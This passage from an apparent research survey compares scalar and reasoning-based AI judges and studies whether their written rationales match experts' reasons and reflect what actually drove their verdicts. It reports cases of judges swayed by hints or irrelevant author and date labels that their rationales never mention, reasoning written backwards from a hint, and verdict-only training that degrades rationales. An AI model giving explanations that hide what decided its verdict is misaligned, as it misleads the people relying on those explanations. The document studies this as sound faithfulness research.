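where $P(y\mid x,r)$ is the probability that the value head's scores give to the correct ranking after reading the rationale $r$. Suppose that probability is 0.9 after one rationale and 0.6 after another. Their logarithms are −0.11 and −0.51, which average −0.31. The first rationale is 0.20 above the average and the second 0.20 below, so training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

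The first column of results gives Kendall's tau on questions like those in the training data, and the others give accuracy in percent on outside benchmarks:

| Judge | Familiar questions | RM-Bench | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Generative | 0.588 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Combined, rewarded for written scores | 0.706 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

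The scalar model beat the generative judge on familiar questions and on PPE correctness but lost by 5.6 points on RM-Bench. Much of that gap came from the hard version of its pairs, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. The scalar model's accuracy fell from 86.7% on the easy version to 61.6% on the hard version, while the generative judge's fell from 86.2% to 75.9%. This fits the Con-J experiment, in which writing rationales made the judge less likely to rely on style.

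Both combined designs beat the generative judge on every measure. A value head that takes the judge's reasoning as input can capture a small preference that a written score would round away. Averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, does the same. The results call for some caution because each figure comes from a single training run. The scalar model also scored answers one at a time, while the other judges were given all the answers together, so some of their advantage over it may come from direct comparison.

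It is doubtful whether LatentRM's text, though it looks like a rationale, gives the reasons for the score. When the written scores ranked the answers wrongly, the value head often ranked them correctly, and did so more often in LatentRM than in the other combined design. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the value head uses the reasoning as evidence instead of copying the written score. That is an advantage for the developer, but a student might read that essay A earned a 6 and essay B an 8, with a paragraph of reasons for each mark, and then learn that A was ranked higher.

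The reasoning can still be useful to that student, because a statement that essay B misquotes its source is true or false regardless of how the value head uses it. Changing the text could also change the final score, whereas changing an explanation written afterwards could not. But the student cannot work out the score from the text, as a reader of an error list can, because how the value head weighs the evidence is as hidden as in any scalar model. Training also rewards the text for helping the value head, not for making sense to a person, so a phrase that means little to a reader could strongly affect the score. The text is therefore better described as evidence that the judge used than as its reasons for the verdict.

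### What the benchmarks measure

Neither kind of judge leads on every benchmark. The table gives the highest accuracies, in percent, reported by Whitehouse and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best number-only judge | Best judge that writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 94.1 (Skywork, 27B) | 93.8 (EvalPlanner, 70B) |
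| PPE preferences | Votes by users of a chatbot site | 68.3 (DeepSeek's scalar model, 27B) | 68.0 (DeepSeek-R1, 671B) |
| PPE correctness | Answers that can be checked, such as mathematics and code | 66.7 (DeepSeek's scalar model, 27B) | 76.5 (DeepSeek-R1, 671B) |
| RM-Bench | Subtle errors and resistance to style | 75.7 (Lee and colleagues' scalar model, 4B) | 88.6 (DeepSeek-R1, 671B) |

Judges that write critiques clearly outperform scalar models on correctness and subtle errors, though one of them, DeepSeek-R1, is a general reasoning model many times larger than the scalar models. The two kinds perform almost equally on RewardBench and users' votes. These results date from 2025 and the first half of 2026 and leave out the strongest current models, so they do not establish which kind leads now.

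Published comparisons can also contain mistakes. Lee and colleagues list J1's larger model at 70.2% on PPE correctness, below LatentRM's 72.1%. But Whitehouse and colleagues reported 72.9% for their J1 model and 70.2% for EvalPlanner, the earlier judge trained on the same pairs. LatentRM therefore did not beat J1 on that benchmark, though it is still impressive for a model with 4 billion parameters.

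A high score on one benchmark may not predict a high score on another. Skywork's scalar model got 94.1% on RewardBench but only 56.6% on users' votes, where guessing would get 50%. None of the four benchmarks directly tests agreement with experts. The votes come from ordinary users, and PPE correctness uses an answer key or an automatic check.

### Comparisons at an equal computing budget

Writing a critique can take as much computation as writing the answer it judges. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared verifiers that write critiques with verifiers that output only a number, giving both the same total compute budget for writing and checking solutions. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

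Writing 32 solutions to a problem took about 24 minutes on one processor. A small number-only verifier checked them all in 1.66 seconds, while a generative verifier that checked each solution twice took 57 minutes. Under a fixed budget, the time saved by using the number-only verifier can go into writing more solutions, which raises the chance that at least one is correct.

Picking the solution that the number-only verifier scored highest out of 32 got 60.8% of problems right, while taking the most common answer got 66.6% without any verifier. Picking by highest score can fail when a few wrong solutions get very high scores. Montgomery and colleagues therefore combined the two methods by adding up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer. Suppose three solutions reach 70, with scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and two reach 72, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. A plain vote picks 70,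 but the totals are 1.0 and 1.7, so the combined method picks 72. The combined method raised accuracy to 68.8%, and a variant that penalizes rare answers reached 69.1%.

The generative verifier also took account of how common each answer was. With 13.8 minutes per problem, the combined number-only method was 15.3 percentage points more accurate. It stayed ahead up to 22.5 minutes, after which extra solutions added little and careful checking became a better use of time. Number-only verification is therefore better for a product that must answer quickly, though an hour of checking may be worthwhile for a single important proof.

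The generative verifier had 32 billion parameters and the number-only verifier had 1.5 billion. Checking 32 solutions once took the generative verifier about 76 times as much computation, but the difference in size alone would account for a factor of roughly 20, so the result does not isolate the computation added by writing. A small generative verifier would use much less computation, though it would probably be less accurate.

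### Accurate judges and good training signals

Developers often want a judge to train another model, and the most accurate judge may not be the best for that purpose. In October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested this with creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained judges of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to choose the better of two stories. Half of the judges reasoned first, and half gave only an A or a B. Both kinds are generative because neither has a value head, but the answer-only judges give a reader no more explanation than a scalar model does.

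The labels came from a 32-billion-parameter reference judge, which was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with those votes 79% of the time. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often at every model size.

Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train story-writing models. The writer produced two stories for a prompt, the judge chose one, and training made stories like it more likely. The reference judge compared stories from different stages of training, and each stage received an Elo rating based on those comparisons. In seven of eight matched settings, the writer trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating than the one trained by the reasoning judge. The average gap was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two comparisons in three. Writers trained by reasoning judges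 also declined more after their peaks, losing 130 points on average compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges.

More training could make a reasoning judge less useful for training a writing model. One judge's agreement with the reference rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but training with the earlier version produced the better writing model. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a judge rewarded only for its verdicts may learn reasoning that works on the training stories but fails on the new kinds of story that the writing model produces.

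Larger judges usually trained better writers. In a formula fitted to the 16 training runs, doubling the size of an answer-only judge was associated with a gain of 136 points for the writer, and doubling the size of a reasoning judge with a gain of 116. The gains continued even when the judge was larger than the writer. A company with a fixed budget might do better with a large answer-only judge than with a small reasoning judge, though the paper did not compare judges at equal cost.

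There are several reasons to doubt that the answer-only judges produced better stories. They were trained by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so the gap may not come from the reasoning. The reference judge was also an answer-only model and may have shared the answer-only judges' preferences. When a different model compared 80 pairs of the best stories, it preferred the answer-only side in only 42. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best writer began with the same line.

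Lee and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they trained chat models on a mixture of conversation, mathematics, code and safety questions. A model trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against one trained with the scalar judge, but only 51.5% against one trained with the generative judge. The LatentRM model won 56.9% against the original model, so by this measure training with the scalar judge may have made the chat model slightly worse. Here too, another language model decided the comparisons. A reasoning judge can look for errors in mathematics and code, but a story has fewer claims to check. This may explain why reasoning helped in this study and not in the other.

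## Whether judges give the same reasons as experts

A judge can agree with an expert's verdict without sharing the expert's reasons. When it chooses between two answers, it may guess right or respond to a feature that usually accompanies the better answer, like the imagined judge that followed length instead of accuracy. In a real case, Con-J reached the right verdict on the soldiers' problem but gave the wrong reason, citing only the good presentation of the answers.

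Rationale match measures this directly, by counting how many of the expert's reasons also appear among the judge's.

### Counting the expert's reasons

In February 2026, researchers at Qwen, Alibaba's language model team, published a large test of rationale match, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They took 1,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts chose the better answer and explained why. GPT-5 split the explanations into separate points, keeping only those that cite something specific in the answers. The researchers checked 93 of these lists by hand and found them faithful to the experts' explanations. They kept cases with three to seven points, and the average list had 4.4.

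Each judge had to list five reasons, in order of importance, before giving its verdict. A matching model then compared the judge's list with the expert's and scored each pair of points from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the judge's point fully covers the expert's, and 0 means it misses the expert's point, contradicts it or is too vague to locate the fault. Each of the judge's points can count toward only one of the expert's, so a broad point like "Answer A ignores the instructions" cannot earn credit for three different failures.

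If $s_{ij}$ is the score for expert point $i$ and judge's point $j$, the total for one case is the highest that any one-to-one pairing $\pi$ can reach:

$$S=\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

Rationale match is the average, over $N$ cases, of this total divided by the number of expert points $n$:

$$\text{rationale match}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

If an expert made three points and the judge's best matches score 1, 0.25 and 0, the result for that case is 1.25/3, or about 0.42.

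One case asks for "powerful ads" for a product called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress and a "count limit" of 100. The experts preferred answer B, and their list has four points:

- Answer A never names the product.
- Answer A uses hashtags, which do not suit the ads.
- Answer A goes over 100 characters.
- Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

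Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, also chose B. The reasons printed for o3-mini are that B has a heading that reads "Under 100 Characters", uses appealing emoji and labels each ad clearly. None of these matches an expert's point, and the first repeats B's own claim about its length without checking it. The larger model, o3, gave three of the experts' four points: that A breaks the limit, that A never names Tips and, against its own choice, that B drops the "in advance" message.

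Across the whole test, too, the two models chose the experts' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale match was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models Wang and colleagues tested recovered only about 40% of the experts' points.

Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety research, that term usually describes a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Their data show mismatched reasons but not an intent to deceive, since a judge that never counts the characters could produce the same result.

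### What a missed reason can mean

Rationale match is the share of the expert's points that the judge also gives. The judge's other reasons don't affect the score, so a match of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of the judge's reasons are wrong. A judge that gives only five sound reasons the experts never mentioned scores 0, while one that gives two of an expert's four reasons and invents three faults scores 0.5.

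The experts' lists are also incomplete, but each can combine the comments of three evaluators and so include more reasons than any one expert gave. In one case, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. The first answer suggests that Geoffrey Howe may have called himself "mesmerized" by her. The combined list contains three criticisms of this answer: it makes an unsupported claim, fails to deny the hypnosis story directly, and includes an irrelevant discussion of metaphor. In the feedback printed in the paper, the third evaluator makes only the first of these points. That expert would score one out of three on the study's measure, below the best model's average.

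In this case, GPT-5 also discarded as irrelevant a comment that "Geoffrey's actual first name was Douglas". But Douglas Hurd was a minister in Thatcher's cabinet, and both answers discuss Geoffrey Howe instead. A judge that noticed the likely mix-up would get no credit for it.

Sound judges can also disagree about what the task requires. The limit of 100 in the request for ads could mean characters or words. Answer A's first slogan has about 120 characters, but the answer's four slogans total only about 65 words. A judge that read the limit as words would have good reason to leave out the experts' third point.

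Other features of the test matter less. A judge gives only five reasons, so it can score at most 0.83 on a list of six points and 0.71 on a list of seven, but most lists are shorter. The lists contain only faults, so a judge that uses some of its five reasons for praise has fewer chances to match.

A model does the matching. Wang and colleagues repeated it with a second model, and the two sets of scores were almost identical ($R^2$ of 0.983). The results are therefore unlikely to reflect one model's quirks, although both models could be stricter or more lenient than a person. The ranking of judges is probably more reliable than the figure of 0.4, because a matcher that is too strict lowers every judge's score. The ranking was also similar on 207 creative-writing cases with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85). GPT-5, one of the top judges, may have had a small advantage on the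 main test because it had also worded the experts' points.

### Naming a known error

Researchers can avoid relying on incomplete expert lists by planting the error themselves. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (October 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a correct answer and a flawed one to each of 2,092 questions in subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Each flawed answer contains one error, which may be an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overstatement or a missing condition. For example, a medical answer might leave out which patients should not take a drug. A good rationale must give the planted error as a reason.

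Li and colleagues took 100 rationales from each of seven judges, all from cases where the verdict was right. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, accepted a rationale only if it named the planted error. General statements that one answer was "more accurate" and complaints about something else did not count. The model accepted 622 of the 700 rationales, or 89%.

A person then reviewed all 78 rejected rationales and 42 of the accepted ones. The reviewer overturned ten rejections and no acceptances, which would raise the number of accepted rationales to 632, or 90%. Six of the ten involved missing conditions, where it can be hard to decide whether a rationale has identified the gap. The reviewer could see the model's decisions, which may have increased agreement between them.

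This is much higher than the 0.4 in the Qwen study, but the task is easier because the two answers differ mainly in one error, and naming it earns full credit. The HelpSteer3 answers differ in many ways, so a judge has to identify several points to score well. The two results are compatible if judges usually find a decisive error when there is only one, but miss much of what experts notice in an ordinary comparison.

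On 245 harder questions, which at least one judge got wrong, the share of right verdicts that came with the right reason ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are too uncertain to rank the judges, since the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%. They can also make a weak judge look better than it is, because they leave out its wrong verdicts. GPT-4o-mini named the right error in 75% of its correct cases, but it was correct so rarely that it gave both the right verdict and the right reason only about 20% of the time, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

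### Essay marks and exam marks

Accidental agreement is easy with pairwise verdicts, but it can also happen with marks on a scale. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, had seven models mark 30 e-mails that American college students had written in Chinese. They compared the models' reasons with a certified rater's. They converted each rationale into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the lists point in the same direction. This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

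GPT-4o's marks agreed best with the rater's, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.86, close to the 0.87 between two human raters. But when its mark matched the rater's, the average similarity of their reasons was only 0.45. OpenAI's o1 had a lower kappa (0.66) but more similar reasons (0.60). For six of the seven models, the average similarity was higher when the marks differed by one point than when they matched, although Hua and colleagues conclude the opposite.

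This may be partly because the measure is too crude to detect agreement. Before comparing the texts, Hua and colleagues used a standard list to remove common words, including "not". "Does not answer the question" and "answers the question" then become nearly the same text. Two raters who discuss the same part of an essay could therefore appear to agree when one praises it and the other criticizes it. The study used only 30 essays and one person's reasons, so it is better evidence that marks and reasons can diverge than of how often they do.

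Experts and judges can also share a reason but give very different marks. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination to three trained examiners and 26 models. The examiners and models all received the same question, marking rules and model answer.

One essay reached the correct conclusions and discussed good faith, but it did not cite Section 1023/1, the legal provision that the model answer treats as decisive. The three examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. Three leading models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All six noticed the missing citation but disagreed about how much it mattered, because the rules award 0 or 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, without specifying how to score this omission.

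Agreement among the examiners was low only on this question. On the ten answers to the other two questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 among the examiners and 0.75 among the three models. (This statistic measures agreement, corrects for chance and works with more than two raters.) On all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the models.

Of the 26 models, 22 gave the three disputed essays average marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. None consistently agreed with the strict examiner. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, giving two of the essays 1 and 0.5, but it gave the third 5.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a judge for its agreement with the examiners as a group would favor the majority view, even though the rules allow both views. Three essays and one strict examiner are too few to show how common such disputes are.

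Rationale match does not guarantee similar scores. In this case, a judge could fully match an expert's point about the citation and still differ from the expert's score by five marks. The written reason is still useful because it shows the student that the dispute is about the rules, not an overlooked citation.

### Rewarding judges for the right reasons

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a judge for its verdict alone. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the reward for the verdict, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, by a score for the reasons:

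$$R=R_{\text{verdict}}\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{m}P_k\,h_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of expert points and $m$ is the number of reasons the judge gave. $h_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches an expert's point and 0 otherwise. $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match. A wrong verdict scores 0, regardless of the reasons.

The formula rewards a judge for putting the experts' reasons first. Suppose an expert made four points, and three of a judge's five reasons match them. If the matches come first, second and fifth, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.65. If they come third, fourth and fifth, it is (0.33 + 0.5 + 0.6)/4, or about 0.36. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

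The table compares this training with training on verdicts alone. All figures are percentages, and the accuracies are for the larger of two judges, which has 30 billion parameters. JudgeBench contains difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Training | RM-Bench accuracy | JudgeBench accuracy | Rationale match, HelpSteer3 | Rationale match, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
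| None | – | – | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 | 37.2 | 25.3 |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons less like the experts'. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, according to a model that labeled them. The reward depends only on the verdict, so the judge earns as much for writing "Response B is more detailed" as for finding the exact error.

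Rewarding the reasons reversed this, but the rise from 25% to 37% was measured on the same kind of data the judge was trained on. On creative writing, the trained judge scored only 1.4 points higher than the untrained model. Much of the 12-point rise may therefore come from learning which faults HelpSteer3's experts often mention. The 6.3-point gain on JudgeBench is more impressive because learning from the experts' reasons improved verdicts on a different test.

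The benefit also extended to a chat model that Wang and colleagues trained with the judge. It scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, compared with 62.0% for a chat model trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard prompts, the two models scored 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

Experts' reasons are expensive to collect, so a developer may have them for only some of the training data. *EnGRICH*, from October 2026, tackles this with 12,000 pairs that have human critiques and 48,000 that have only a preferred answer. A helper model learns from the human critiques to list the points that a good critique should cover, and then writes such lists for the other pairs too. A second helper marks each point as covered, missing or misstated in the judge's critique. If $c$ points are covered, $u$ are missing and $e$ are misstated, the critique's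 score is

$$\frac{2c}{2c+u+2e}$$

A critique that covers three points and misses two gets a score of 6/8, or 0.75. If it misstates one of those two points instead of leaving it out, the score falls to 6/9, or 0.67. The judge receives this score as a bonus only when its verdict is right. When all its attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, it is shown the list of points, marked to show which ones it missed or misstated, but not the right verdict. It then tries again.

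The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, across seven benchmarks for two judges trained in this way and for the alternatives:

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen method | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

This result may not contradict the Qwen study. Rewarding the reasons by its method did no better than rewarding verdicts alone, but that method needs human reasons for every pair, so it could use only the 12,000 pairs with critiques, a fifth of the data available to the verdict-only judges. It still almost equalled those judges, which suggests that the critiques were valuable. The comparison does not show which method would do better if every pair had a critique.

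The critiques also improved, but how good they look depends on the measure. In cases where all the compared judges were right, the larger judge's critiques overlapped with the human ones by only 19%. On a looser measure, where a critique is acceptable if it agrees with more than half of the core human argument, about 83% of the larger judge's correct verdicts had an acceptable critique. GPT-5.5 did the grading for both measures. In a more practical test, which didn't involve matching critiques to human ones, other models used the critiques to revise their answers, and EnGRICH's critiques led to larger improvements than those of the other judges.

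### Inferring reasons that raters never wrote down

Most datasets contain ratings without reasons. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the reasons for human ratings of stories, essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot replies. They had a reasoning model rate each text 16 times and kept the first attempt whose rating matched the human one. They treated the reasoning in that attempt as a stand-in for what the rater had thought.

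They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on these texts, reasoning and ratings. Its average agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.197 to 0.281. Training it on the ratings alone gave 0.191. That version also had to rate without reasoning first, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the reconstructed reasons from the effect of doing any reasoning before rating.

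The reasons can also help models that developers cannot retrain. Zhang and colleagues had a language model turn the reasons into more detailed rating guidelines. The original guidelines for a story's complexity describe a 2 as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". The new ones add that these elements are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected, and require the rater to identify the characters, events and themes before choosing a number. For one story that people had rated 2, Claude first gave a 1 and DeepSeek a 3, but both gave a 2 under the new guidelines. Across all the tasks and four leading models, average agreement with people rose from 0.316 to 0.361.

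This is good evidence that the reconstructed reasons are useful, but weak evidence that raters had them in mind. With 16 attempts, a model that picked ratings at random on a five-point scale would match the human rating at least once in 97% of cases, whatever its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can match a person's rating without matching their thoughts, and their datasets contain no human reasons to compare. The method also failed on one of the most subjective tasks, rating how engaging a story is, where training on the reasons from DeepSeek-R1 cut the small model's agreement with people from 0.275 to 0.048.

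## Whether the written reasons are what produced the score

A judge could give every reason on an expert's list and still have reached its verdict on other grounds. For example, a judge that always prefers longer answers might write a paragraph about accuracy that any expert would agree with. Experiments on language models in general, and a smaller number on judges, show that written reasons often leave out something that influenced the result. Researchers disagree about whether such omissions make the reasons unfaithful or only incomplete.

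### Support, plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. Answer A approves the combination, answer B advises against it, and a judge prefers B. It might give any of these reasons:

- "B warns that the combination can cause bleeding, and A does not." This reason supports the verdict, because it is true and a good ground for preferring B.
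- "B cites a 2019 trial of 400 patients." This reason is plausible, because it would convince a reader who did not look for the trial. If the trial does not exist, it gives the verdict no support.
- "B is longer." This reason is faithful if length decided the matter, though it is a poor reason and would convince few readers.

The warning about bleeding would support the verdict even if the judge had responded only to length.

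Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They also argue that people cannot test faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who knew how the model reached its decision would not need one. Readers' opinions measure plausibility. Comparing a model's reasons with human-written ones does not test faithfulness either, so rationale match shows whether a judge identified what an expert identified, but not whether that affected its verdict.

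A rationale that helps readers isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the right verdicts more often and make better decisions, but the highlights would always misrepresent what the model had relied on.

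Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it must lose information, and a critic can always find a case where it fails. They propose asking whether explanations are faithful enough to be useful for a particular task or kind of input.

Judges that give good reasons can still be easy to sway. In the planted-error test by Li and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest share of right verdicts with the right reason. It also had the largest drop in accuracy of the seven judges, 47 points on average, between JudgeBench and a counterpart whose answers contain features designed to bias a judge.

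### Why writing the reasons first does not settle the matter

A judge that writes its rationale before its score has already processed the answers, and any leaning it has at that point can shape the reasons it writes. Let $c$ be an irrelevant cue, such as a label that names an answer's author. The formula for reason-first judging then becomes

$$P(s \mid x,c)=\sum_r P(r \mid x,c)\,P(s \mid x,c,r)$$

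The cue can influence the verdict directly, through the second factor, or by changing which reasons the judge writes, through the first.

Suppose two answers are equally good, and the judge writes a rationale favoring the first half the time. It picks the first answer 90% of the time after such a rationale and 10% of the time after one favoring the second. Now suppose that labeling the first answer "written by an expert" raises the share of rationales favoring it to 80%. Its chance of winning then rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The rationale affects the verdict, since a different one would probably have led to a different choice. But the rationales may never mention the label, even though it is the only reason the first answer now wins more often.

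Models can write reasons for a verdict they already have. Con-J's developers relied on this when they told the model which answer was better and had it write a judgment to match. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests whether models also do this when nobody has given them the answer. It recorded models' internal activity before they began to reason, then compared questions that ended in different answers. The average difference in activity was enough to predict the final answer to other questions. Shifting the activity along that difference made the models change their answers, so the pattern helped produce them.

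When the researchers pushed a model toward a wrong answer, its written reasoning sometimes contained false premises, sometimes drew the answer from true premises that didn't support it, and often did both. A judge with an early leaning could go wrong in the same ways, by inventing a fault in the answer it is about to reject or by treating a trivial fault as decisive. However, the experiment did not involve judges, and an early leaning is harmless when it is correct.

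*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced how a model reached its answer to a trigonometry problem. They had given it the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, with an intermediate value of 0.8. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

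Barez and colleagues expect written reasoning to be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. The cable problem fits this description better than a comparison of two short stories does. A judge can prefer one story without writing anything, so its written reasons can more easily be arguments for a preference it already has.

### Changing something irrelevant

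Researchers can test faithfulness without seeing inside a model by changing something that should not affect the verdict and checking whether it does. If it does, a complete explanation of the verdict would mention what they changed.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern. The models instead argued in detail for whichever option they had picked, even when it was wrong.

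Two years later, a group led by Yanda Chen at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put an answer in the prompt as a hint and looked at cases where it influenced the model. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another study they cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, only 7%. Reasoning training seems to help, but the rates depend heavily on the hints.

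Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) applied the method to judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Six models chose the better response in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. After each pair, the prompt included made-up labels for the responses' authors or dates, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and "Response 2 was written a long time ago (in 1950)". The researchers then swapped the labels and had the model judge the same pair again.

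The table gives results for five of the judges. The shift is how many percentage points more often a judge chose the first text when that text, rather than the second, had the 2025 label. The other columns give the percentage of written reasons that mentioned the dates.

| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Reasons mentioning dates | Shift, stories | Reasons mentioning dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
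| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories and never mentioned the dates. Labels for the author's education had similarly large effects. Qwen3's story choices shifted by 74 points toward authors labeled "educated", and 13% of its reasons mentioned education. Gender and ethnicity had little consistent effect. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier test, likewise found that judges favored newer labels and never mentioned them.

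A date is sometimes relevant. An answer about genetics from 1950 may well be out of date, so a judge that prefers the newer one could be using the label sensibly. This justification is weaker for stories, where the judges almost never mentioned the dates. The prompt also asked for the choice before the reason, so the experiment shows how judges explain a choice they have already written down, not how they behave when they give the reason first.

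Some judges also mentioned labels that had little effect. On factual questions, 46% of Qwen3's reasons mentioned the authors' ethnicity, but swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. The shift is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Even so, counting mentions is a poor way to estimate how much a label influenced a judge.

All six models are now old, but newer judges also respond to irrelevant features. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on judges that included GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The median 2026 language model changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These figures cover only the judges' verdicts, not their written reasons, so newer judges may be better at mentioning what influenced them.

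### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the usual conclusion from such tests. A model performs many computations at once and has to compress them into a few sentences, so an account that leaves out a hint may be accurate but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning did not mention it at least 80% of the time. They then ran other tests on that reasoning.

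One test replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning was contributing to it. In many settings, over 20% of the reasoning that didn't mention the hint passed this test, and 60% did in the best setting. Another test trains the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. At least half of one model's reasoning passed, but this test is lenient because a long argument passes if any one of its steps matters.

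Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. If $n$ attempts end in the hinted answer and $c$ of them mention the hint, the probability that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen attempts mentions it is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 2 of 10 attempts mention the hint, the probability that a random draw from those 10 includes at least one mention is 0.20 for one attempt and 0.67 for four. With the professor hint, one model reached about 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting.

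The figure of 0.9 is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its attempts would reach about 0.9 after 16 independent attempts, and most users read only one. The result does show that the model can report the hint, so a developer who samples many rationales for the same verdict might discover an influence that any single rationale would probably omit.

Zaman and Srivastava's strongest point is that a hint can act through reasoning that never mentions it, as the expert label does in the example above. They found evidence of this, which means that such reasoning helped produce the verdict. But a reader may still not learn why the verdict came out as it did. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to disclose every critical cause, and by that standard a rationale that omits a decisive label fails even if each sentence is accurate. The dispute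 is therefore partly about what to call the omission, which is serious either way for someone whose story lost because of a label.

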